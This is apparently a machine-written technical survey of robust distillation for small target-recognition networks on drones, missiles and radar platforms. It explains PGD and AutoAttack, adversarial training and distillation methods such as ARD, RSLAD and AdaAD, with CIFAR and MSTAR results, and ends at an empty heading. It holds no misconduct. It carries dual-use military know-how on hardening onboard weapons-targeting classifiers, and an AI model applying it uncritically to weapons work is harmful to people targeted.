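# Distilling adversarial robustness into small target-recognition models

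## Small recognition models, adversarial attack and distillation

Target recognition means assigning an object in sensor imagery to a class, such as a type of vehicle or ship. On a drone, missile or ground vehicle, a neural network does this on a small onboard computer, using camera, infrared or radar images. An opponent can make the network choose the wrong class by deliberately altering an image slightly. Large networks can learn to resist such alterations fairly well, but small ones gain less from the same training. Robust distillation is one attempt to close this gap. It trains a small network (the student) to copy the outputs of a large one (the teacher) that already resists attack. Most research on the method uses small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and only a little uses radar images of military targets.

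### Why the on-board network is small

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone manufacturers. It divides target recognition into detecting an object of interest, classifying it, and tracking it as it moves. Robust distillation applies to the classification step. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links, so a drone cannot rely on sending its video to a bigcomputer for processing. Manufacturers therefore sell recognition software on a module that contains a chip and sometimes a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. These modules go into first-person-view drones, long-range strike drones and turrets on ground vehicles. CSIS found that the companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, because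 these run quickly on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them when conditions at the front change.

In August 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published *Semantically-Aware ISR*, a call for proposals that gives power and speed targets for small drones. ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and the call excludes weapon release, so its figures describe scouting drones. DARPA puts the power available for computing on a small drone such as the RQ-11B Raven at single-digit watts. It wants prototypes that draw at most 5 watts and get from a camera frame to a finished result within 500 milliseconds, with eventual targets of 2 watts and 250 milliseconds. According to the agency, neither large vision-language models nor conventional deep-learning trackers can run on board at that power.

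Memory is the other limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data-centre chips can hold a large model and all its intermediate results, while many on-board devices have little working memory. Chips designed for on-board use also do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data-centre chips. A more powerful chip does not help much on a small drone, because it needs a larger battery than the drone can lift.

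Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radar echoes, by day or night and through cloud. Some operators want to classify what these images show on board the satellite or aircraft that carries the radar. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) design compact hardware for this purpose. They note that the usual defence against altered images tends to require a wider or deeper network, which adds computation to every classification. They also argue that classifiers are more vulnerable to small alterations in SAR images than in photographs, because SAR images are noisy and low in contrast.

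### Adversarial examples and the threat model

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for a classifier that scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. Given an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y, an adversarial example is another image that the classifier assigns to a different class, that lies within a distance ε (epsilon) of x, and that is still a valid image, with every pixel inside the normal brightness range. The threat model specifies how distance is measured, how large ε is and what the attacker knows.

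Research on robust distillation nearly always measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) and sets the limit, ε, to 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each can rise or fall by up to 8, about three per cent of the range. A pixel with brightness 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. All pixels may change at once, each becoming brighter or darker independently.

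The attacker in this model knows everything about the network, including its weights. This is a harsh assumption for a fielded drone, and the Ukrainian firms in the CSIS report encrypt their on-board software to prevent such access. Researchers still make the assumption because a network that withstands an attacker who has the weights will also withstand one who lacks them, as long as both keep to the same budget. The budget is the more doubtful assumption. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and attacks designed for radar follow different rules.

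Random noise does far less damage than a perturbation chosen by an attacker. In *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) added slight random noise to every pixel of radar images of vehicles, and the accuracy of a standard small network fell from 97.26% to 95.33%. By contrast, the one undefended network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, classifies 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly but 0.0% of attacked ones. The two tests differ in their images and in the size of the change, but the fall to zero is due to the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation rather than to those differences.

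### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to carry out that search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established both as an attack and as a training tool. It relies on the loss L, the number that training normally pushes down and that is large when the network's answer is wrong. PGD leaves the weights θ alone and changes the image to push the loss up:

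x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π [ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ) ]

The attack usually begins at x plus a small random change. It then computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount η. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest edge. For example, a pixel that started at brightness 100 and climbed to 110 returns to 108, the upper edge of its range. The attack then repeats the gradient step and projection from the new image.

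Ten steps of 2/255 each is a common setting during training. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it for small students, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses it for some of the largest robust networks. Without the projection, ten such steps could move a pixel 20/255 from its starting value, so the attack can cross the whole allowed range and come back. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

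Mądry and colleagues thought PGD was strong enough to serve as a test of robustness. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### What AutoAttack adds, and what robust accuracy means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The ideal measure would be the share of images that no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify, but computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on that share, because another attack may succeed where the tested one failed, and a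 weak attack can overestimate it by a wide margin.

Croce and Hein showed that PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. They traced this to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. When they divided one published model's raw scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, PGD found many adversarial examples that it had missed before. Researchers call this false appearance of robustness gradient masking.

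Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so gradient masking cannot stop it. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but a couple of cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

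For a soundly trained network, the two tests usually differ by less. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 46% against their own PGD attack, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack. Still, PGD and AutoAttack figures are not directly comparable. For radar, Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under PGD alone, so their numbers may well be somewhat too high.

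RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its organisers also record any lower figure from an attack better suited to the model. They reject designs that mostly just obstruct the attack, such as networks with zero gradients or random variation in their answers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 robust models in the list for CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255, with average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. A very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A variant of it called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and it ranks second.

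Probably no person or model can get a perfect score on attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimate that humans would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, because in the remaining images the attack has in effect erased the object or drawn in another one. Three people is a small sample, but the estimate agrees with the limit the group had derived separately from how robustness grows with model size and data.

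### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds, for each training image, the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In practice, PGD approximates this perturbation. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss E on those worst cases. Each adjustment makes the old perturbations out of date, so the next batch of images needs new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

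Robustness also reduces clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity, the range of functions it can represent, to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. They suggest this is because the boundary between classes has to bend around a whole box of allowed changes at every image, instead of just passing between points.

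TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from 2019, uses a loss with two terms. The first rewards the correct class on the unaltered image, and the second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked images. A weight between the terms sets how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness.

### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described ordinary distillation in 2015 as a way to make compact networks more accurate, not to defend them against attacks. A normal training label is "hard", giving the correct class a probability of one and every other class zero. In distillation, the student also trains on soft labels, which are the teacher's full set of class probabilities. For a picture of a truck, the teacher might give 95% to truck, 4.7% to automobile and 0.2% to ship. Unlike the hard label, these probabilities indicate that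 the truck looks a good deal like a car and hardly at all like a ship. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), which adapts the idea to robustness, notes that a student trained this way can outperform an identical network trained from scratch.

When a teacher is very confident, the small numbers are too close to zero to have much effect on training. A temperature τ corrects for this. Both networks divide their raw scores by τ before turning them into probabilities. If the raw scores for truck, automobile and ship are 6, 3 and 0, then τ = 1 yields the percentages above, and τ = 3 yields 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same while the differences among the wrong classes become visible. In the form that Zi and colleagues give, the student S minimises

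(1 − α) · CE( S(x), y ) + α · τ² · KL( S(x; τ), T(x; τ) )

CE is the cross-entropy between the student's answer and the hard label y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of the teacher T, and is zero when they match. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. A higher temperature τ shrinks the gradient of the KL term, and the factor τ² restores it. The loss uses only unaltered images x, so it does not require the student to match the teacher on attacked images.

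### The data and the networks

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A related set, CIFAR-100, has a hundred classes and therefore far fewer images of each. The experiments in *MMARD* (2025), a distillation method, still use these two datasets, with the same students and teachers that Zi and colleagues chose in 2021.

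MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is the standard radar dataset. Its 128 by 128 pixel images show ten classes of vehicle. The split that Fein-Ashley and colleagues use has 2,747 training images, or about 275 per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and 2,425 test images. An ordinary small network still reaches 97.26% clean accuracy on it. MSTAR is thus an easy test when the images are unaltered, and high clean accuracy there gives little idea of how a recogniser would perform in the field. FUSAR-Ship, the other radar dataset in this research, contains satellite SAR images of ships.

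The usual students are ResNet-18, a plain 18-layer image classifier, and MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones. The teachers are WideResNets. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width as a multiple of a basic design. Zi and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES as their CIFAR-10 teacher and a WideResNet-70-16 as their CIFAR-100 teacher. The CIFAR-10 teacher has 53.08% robust accuracy and ranks 67th on RobustBench today, which means that much of the published evidence on distillation comes from a teacher well below the current best.

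| Network | Usual role | Parameters (millions) | Memory at 4 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Student | about 2.3 | about 9 MB |
| ResNet-18 | Student | about 11 | about 45 MB |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Teacher, CIFAR-10 | about 46 | about 185 MB |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Teacher, CIFAR-100 | 267 | about 1,070 MB |

Among large networks, a smaller one can be more robust than a larger one. By training on more data, Bartoldson and colleagues got a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters to beat an earlier record-holding WideResNet-70-16, more than three times its size, by about one point under AutoAttack. The smaller network still has about seven times as many parameters as ResNet-18 and more than thirty times as many as MobileNetV2.

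## How a robust teacher trains a small student

Ordinary distillation uses only unaltered images, so a student may not pick up its teacher's robustness along with its accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* tested this in 2019, with mixed results. Later methods therefore attack the student while it trains. Nearly all the results below come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. One set comes from larger photographs, and none come from radar images.

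### Distillation on clean images

A student does not gain robustness from a teacher that has none. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, a MobileNetV2 taught by an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.53% accuracy on clean images but 0% under a 20-step PGD attack. The teacher had 94.75% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

An adversarially trained ResNet-18 was a much better teacher. It had 76.54% clean and 44.46% robust accuracy, and a MobileNetV2 trained only on clean images to copy its outputs reached 38.21% robust accuracy. Direct adversarial training gave the same small network 46.90% robust accuracy, but it took 41 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 5 hours for distillation on clean images.

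Most of this transfer disappears when hard labels enter the loss. The student that reached 38.21% robust accuracy was trained with α = 1, which puts all the weight on the teacher's soft labels. Robust accuracy fell to 28.36% with α = 0.99 and to 9.65% with α = 0.95, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. Temperature mattered much less, and any value from 10 to 100 gave robust accuracy between 38% and 39%. Adding random crops and mirror images of the training photographs raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, because the student learned from the teacher's outputs on more images.

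Larger teachers produced less robust students. A WideResNet-34-10 teacher had 45.75% robust accuracy, slightly more than the ResNet-18, but its MobileNetV2 student reached only 5.46%. A second WideResNet, trained with TRADES, had 56.61% robust accuracy, and its student reached 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 28.36% and the student reached 1.30%.

The 5.46% student had a clean accuracy of 92.49%, eight points above its teacher's, so it had not learned to behave like its teacher. One likely explanation is that the WideResNet had fitted the training photographs so closely that its soft labels for them were almost hard, leaving the student little to copy except the correct answers.

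### Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, was an earlier attempt to get robustness from distillation, but its teacher was not robust. The teacher trains only on class labels, and a student with the same architecture then learns the teacher's soft labels at a high temperature. The student resisted one kind of attack that changes only a few pixels, and for a while the method seemed to be a real defence.

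The apparent robustness was gradient masking caused by the temperature. Suppose the student trains at a temperature of 30 and learns to give one class 95% and another 5%. After division by 30, the two scores must differ by about 3, so the raw scores must differ by nearly 90. In use, the network no longer divides its scores, so the wrong class gets a probability of around 10⁻³⁸, too small to give PGD a usable gradient. But the network's decisions are as easy to change as before. Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2016 and 2017 with attacks that did not depend on the vanished gradient and broke the defence under three measures of distance.

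Distillation therefore cannot create robustness just by softening labels. Some network has to face attacks during training, either the teacher or the student.

### Matching the teacher's input gradients

Distillation on clean images constrains the student only at the training images, even when the teacher is robust. Two networks can give the same output for a photograph but respond very differently when its pixels change. The input gradient, the set of per-pixel slopes that PGD follows, describes this response.

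For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes roughly in a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

If every pixel value may move by up to ε, the loss can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values across its three color channels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with ε set to 8/255, an attacker can raise the loss by about 4.8 if the average absolute slope is 0.05, but by only about 0.48 if it is 0.005. A student that matched its teacher's outputs but had slopes ten times as large would therefore be easy to fool.

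Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, therefore added the slopes to what the student must copy. Their method, KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment), minimises

λ₁ · CE( S(x), y ) + λ₂ · τ² · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + λ₃ · ‖ ∇ₓCE( S(x), y ) − ∇ₓCE( T(x), y ) ‖₂

The first two terms are ordinary distillation. The third is the distance between the student's and the teacher's input gradients, and the λs are weights. All three terms use clean images, so training the student doesn't require generating adversarial examples.

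Shao and colleagues prove that a KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher if the student brings the KDIGA loss to zero on every image and the networks are linear over the whole range of perturbations for which the teacher's answer is guaranteed. A small student is unlikely to meet either condition. On 1,000 test photographs, the group measured how far each network's loss departed from a straight line for perturbations within 8/255. The departure was 4.9 for the KDIGA student, about twenty times its average loss on clean images, and 10.3 after ordinary distillation. Matching gradients therefore makes the loss more linear, but not nearly enough for the proof to apply.

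The accuracies are consistent with this. With a TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, a MobileNetV2 student had 5.97% robust accuracy after ordinary distillation and 17.81% with KDIGA, with clean accuracy of about 93% both times. The teacher's robust accuracy was 56.68%. Against a smaller attack budget of 2/255, where a linear approximation is more accurate, KDIGA raised the student's robust accuracy from 24.63% to 44.49%. Shao and colleagues gave hard labels half the weight in all these runs, which probably limited every student's robustness.

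KDIGA also improved robustness on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. A ResNet-18 student's accuracy under PGD rose from 1.5% to 37.5%, compared with 59.4% for its adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher. That test allowed changes of only 0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than one brightness level out of 255. At 0.01, the student's accuracy was 9.2% and the teacher's was 49.0%. Gradient matching thus recovers part of the robustness that clean-image distillation loses, mostly against very small perturbations.

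### Training under attack

The more effective remedy is to compare the two networks at the perturbed images where the student does worst. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the method that *Adversarially Robust Distillation* introduced, repeats four steps for each batch of training images:

1. Run PGD against the student, with the usual ten steps, to raise its cross-entropy loss on the correct class. The result is the attacked image x′.
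2. Query the teacher on the unaltered image x and take its soft label.
3. Compare the student's output on x′ with that soft label.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Written as a loss, this is

min over θ of E [ (1 − α) · CE( S(x), y ) + α · τ² · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) ]

ARD's loss differs from the ordinary distillation loss only in the KL term, where the student receives x′ while the teacher still receives x. The student thus learns to give the teacher's answer for x everywhere in the box of allowed changes centred on x. Compared with adversarial training, ARD replaces the hard label with the teacher's soft label.

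Because the teacher receives only unaltered images, a developer can compute its outputs once and store them. The large teacher network then adds almost nothing to training time. ARD took 41.06 hours, compared with 41.09 for adversarial training.

With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached 38.21% robust accuracy through distillation on clean images and 50.22% through ARD. The ARD result is 3.3 points higher than direct adversarial training achieved and also exceeds the teacher's 44.46%. ARD also worked with teachers that had failed under clean-image distillation. With a TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose from 21.69% to 50.42%. On CIFAR-100, an ARD student reached 27.64%, compared with 1.30% for clean-image distillation and 28.36% for its teacher. The CIFAR-100 ARD run kept a small weight on the hard labels (α = 0.93).

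The ResNet-18 teacher was weak, so the student's lead over it is limited evidence that a student can beat its teacher. Zi and colleagues later trained the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training and got 83.38% clean accuracy and 49.11% under PGD, compared with 76.54% and 44.46% for this teacher. The student's lead would shrink to about one point against that better-trained ResNet-18.

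In another experiment, a MobileNetV2 student trained by ARD still reached 44.61% when its ResNet-18 teacher had no robustness, so most of the student's robustness comes from attacking it during training. The robust ResNet-18 added 5.6 points. Without it, plain adversarial training would have worked better than ARD.

These scores all come from 20-step PGD. AutoAttack did not exist in 2019, but the student of the TRADES-trained WideResNet stayed robust under stronger versions of PGD, with 49.98% accuracy against 1,000 steps. Zi and colleagues later trained a MobileNetV2 with ARD and measured 48.34% under AutoAttack, so gradient masking does not explain much of the result.

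A faster variant uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the student's weights. It cuts training to about 5 hours but lowers the student's robust accuracy to about 37%.

### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a photograph shows a truck, and the possible classes are truck, automobile and ship. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% for the unaltered photograph. PGD then alters the photograph, and the student assigns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%.

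With the temperature at 1, the KL loss adds up p · ln(p/q) over the classes, where p is the target probability and q is the student's. A class with a target of zero contributes nothing. Under the hard label, the target is 100% truck:

1 · ln(1 / 0.50) = 0.693

This is the same number that cross-entropy gives. Under the teacher's soft label, the loss is

0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.50) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.40) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.10)
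= 0.236 − 0.118 − 0.035
= 0.083

Other student outputs bring out the difference between the two labels:

| Student's output on the attacked image (truck, automobile, ship) | Loss under the hard label | Loss under the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.693 | 0.083 |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.693 | 0.361 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.020 | 0.650 |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 0.357 | 0 |

The hard-label loss depends only on the student's probability for truck, so it is the same whether the attack has moved the student towards automobile, which resembles a truck, or towards ship, which does not. The soft-label loss is more than four times as large for ship as for automobile.

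The disagreement is larger in the 98% row, where the confident answer is nearly perfect under the hard label but the worst in the table under the soft label. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, suggest that this penalty on overconfidence is one reason soft labels help. When a network is less certain about a training image, its outputs can change less steeply around that image, so an attacker gains less from each small change.

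The hard label also pushes the student's raw scores harder than the soft label does. The push on each score is the target probability minus the student's probability. For the output in the first row, the hard label pushes truck up by 0.50, automobile down by 0.40 and ship down by 0.10. The soft label pushes them in the same directions by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and stops once truck reaches 70%. The hard label keeps pushing truck towards 100% on an attacked image, which the student may lack the capacity to reach.

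Training the student partly on the true label can still help. Maroto and colleagues trained students on a mixture of the true label and the teacher's output, both applied to the attacked image. With a robust teacher, the best mixture was mostly the teacher's output, with a little of the true label to correct the teacher's mistakes. When a ResNet-18 learned from another ResNet-18 this way, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.99% to 47.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.67% to 24.61% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the larger gain to the many similar classes in CIFAR-100, since the teacher's output contains more useful information when several wrong answers are nearly right.

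### What later methods change

ARD leaves open what the attack maximises and what the student has to match, and four later methods differ on these two points. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) proposed introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*. Zi and colleagues proposed robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed AdaAD in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) describes an add-on called IGDM.

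| Method | Attack step: x′ maximises | Matching step: the student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | CE( S(x′), y ) | (1 − α) · CE( S(x), y ) + α · τ² · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) |
| IAD | CE( S(x′), y ) | KL( S(x′), T(x) ) + (1 − w) · KL( S(x′), S(x) ) |
| RSLAD | KL( S(x′), T(x) ) | (1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) |
| AdaAD | KL( S(x′), T(x′) ) | (1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x′), T(x′) ) |
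| IGDM | Same as the method it extends | That method's loss, plus a term that brings the two networks' input gradients closer |

The IAD row shows the version built on ARD, with the settings for CIFAR. The weight w depends on the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image. The table leaves out AdaAD's optional temperature.

**IAD and the unreliable teacher.** A teacher is trained to withstand attacks on itself, but in distillation the attacks target the student. Zhu and colleagues found that a teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked images fell during training, because PGD produced harder images as the student grew more robust. When the teacher misclassifies an attacked image, which differs only slightly from the original, its guidance on that image is doubtful.

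IAD therefore adds a second target, the student's own output on the clean image, which TRADES also uses. The teacher's target has weight w = p^β and the student's own output has weight 1 − w, where p is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the attacked image and β is 0.1 in the main experiments. The student's own output gets a weight of about 0.07 at p = 0.5 and 0.37 at p = 0.01. Its weight is zero for the first 60 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, because an untrained student's output is not a useful target.

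IAD was only slightly more robust than ARD. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18, IAD raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from ARD's 48.05% to 48.66%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point.

**Soft labels in RSLAD.** ARD uses the true class in its attack and in its clean-image term. In RSLAD, Zi and colleagues replaced the true class in both with the teacher's soft label, so the attack searches for the image on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's output on the clean image. They argue that a hard label discards information about how a robust network divides its probability among the classes. They also noted that TRADES, which outperforms plain adversarial training, trains a network on its own soft outputs, and they interpreted this as distillation without a separate teacher. The soft labels have to come from a robust network.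 In their tests, labels from an ordinary teacher and smoothed hard labels did not improve robustness.

**AdaAD and the fixed target.** In ARD, IAD and RSLAD, the student learns to match one teacher output, T(x), across the whole box of allowed changes. But the teacher's own output varies within that box. For example, it may give "truck" a probability of 70% at the centre and 55% near a corner where the image looks more like an automobile. Huang and colleagues argue that using the same target everywhere forces the student's output to vary less than the teacher's, and that this lowers the student's clean accuracy.

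AdaAD gives both networks the same perturbed image, chosen to make their outputs differ as much as possible, and trains the student to match the teacher's output on it. The student need not misclassify this image, so the perturbation can be larger without setting impossible targets. Huang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 32/255 and kept it at 8/255 in testing. The AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 student rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, compared with 51.79% for its WideResNet-34-10 teacher. With the same change, every other method they tested fell below 40%.

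AdaAD slows training because it has to compute gradients through the teacher at every attack step and cannot rely on stored outputs. One pass through a WideResNet-34-10 teacher takes about 70 times as many operations as one through a MobileNetV2 student. The extra computation happens only during training, so the finished student runs as fast as any other model of its size.

**IGDM.** *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* combines gradient matching, the idea behind KDIGA, with adversarial training. Robust networks are close to linear around each image, so if two of them have the same output and gradient at one point, their outputs will roughly agree at nearby points too. In tests on CIFAR-100, adding IGDM to existing methods brought a ResNet-18 student's gradients closer to its teacher's and made the student more robust. The two networks' outputs also agreed better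 under random noise, which suggests that the student had learned more than how to respond to one attack. Results with KDIGA also support the combination. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, ARD alone gave 20.73%, and adding gradient matching raised this to as much as 27.50%.

There is some evidence against the changes in RSLAD and AdaAD. The ARD paper had already reported that an attack based on KL lowered clean accuracy without raising robust accuracy, and that training the student to copy the teacher's output on attacked images lowered both. Each experiment made only one change to ARD. RSLAD also removes the hard labels from the clean-image term, and AdaAD changes the attack and the target together, so the changes may work only in combination. The temperature may also matter, since ARD used 30 on CIFAR-10 and RSLAD uses 1.

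Comparisons are fairest when the same group trains every method with the same teacher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. A ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.04% with plain adversarial training, 50.01% with ARD, 50.10% with IAD, 51.49% with RSLAD and 52.02% with AdaAD. The order changed for the smaller student, MobileNetV2, which reached 50.28% with RSLAD, 49.95% with AdaAD, 48.67% with ARD and 48.06% with IAD. For MobileNetV2, ARD improved on adversarial training by 3.6 points, and RSLAD added another 1.6.

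### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*CIARD* (2025) addresses the loss of clean accuracy by using two teachers. One is an ordinary ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and no robustness to PGD, and the other is a robust WideResNet-34-10. The student copies the ordinary teacher on clean images and the robust teacher on attacked ones. A push loss also moves the student's output away from the ordinary teacher's on attacked images that the ordinary teacher misclassifies.

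CIARD also addresses the decline that Zhu and colleagues observed in the teacher. After 50 of the 300 passes through the training set, the robust teacher also starts training on the student's attacked images, at a very low learning rate, so that it stays accurate on them. On CIFAR-10, this retraining raised the student's accuracy under PGD by 0.19 points, and the push loss added another 0.51.

*CIARD* reports average gains of 5.87% in clean accuracy and 3.53% in resistance to attacks. In its detailed results, a ResNet-18 student trained with CIARD reached 88.87% clean accuracy, against 83.99% with RSLAD, but its accuracy under PGD was lower, at 51.70% against 53.94%. With MobileNetV2, the PGD gap was wider, at 47.67% against 53.25%. CIARD beats RSLAD under PGD only when clean and robust accuracy are averaged, and the paper's main comparisons do not include AutoAttack. CIARD suits a recogniser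 that will mostly process unaltered images, but RSLAD is the better choice if attacks are the main concern.

*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single teacher but trains the student on a balance of the teacher's soft labels for the clean and attacked images. It also modifies PGD with an idea from image segmentation. Early attack steps concentrate on images the student still classifies correctly, and later steps give more weight to those it already misclassifies, so that they stay misclassified.

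On CIFAR-10, DARD gave a ResNet-18 student 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.97 points more than ARD, with slightly lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it gained 1.90 points, reaching 23.44%. But the ARD baseline was weak. It scored 45.78% on CIFAR-10, below plain adversarial training at 46.63%, whereas Zi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found ARD two to three points better than adversarial training. DARD's main results also include neither RSLAD nor AdaAD. The teacher was a ResNet-56, which in its usual CIFAR form has under a million parameters, fewer than a tenth of the student's, so the results are poor evidence about distilling a large network into a small one.

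The newest variant is collaboratively guided adversarial robust distillation (CGARD), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. Earlier methods query the teacher on the clean image or on one chosen to be difficult for the student. CGARD also looks for a teacher-favourable image, a slightly altered version of the original on which the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class. Li and colleagues motivate this with a bound showing that the more confident the teacher is on an image, the larger the perturbation needed to change its answer. The bound applies only to the teacher, so whether the student benefits has to be tested by experiment.

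For each photograph, CGARD searches for two altered images at once, one for the student and one for the teacher, both within 8/255 of the original. The search maximises the disagreement between the student's output on its image and the teacher's output on the other. If a step makes the teacher less confident in the correct class than it was on the original photograph, CGARD resets the teacher's image to the original and continues the search from there. The student then trains on its own altered image using two soft labels, the teacher's output on the teacher's image (weight 0.3) and the teacher's output on the student's image (weight 0.7).

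A ResNet-18 student trained with either label alone reached about 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and one trained with both reached 52.46%. Accuracy was 1.45 points lower when Li and colleagues fixed the teacher's image first and then attacked the student, instead of searching for the two images jointly.

CGARD improved robust accuracy over the best earlier method in each case, by 0.44 points for ResNet-18 and 0.58 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, and by 0.49 and 0.72 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.32 and 0.92 points. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, so each gain is weak evidence by itself. All four gains are positive, which is better evidence of a real but small improvement.

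## How much robustness a small student loses

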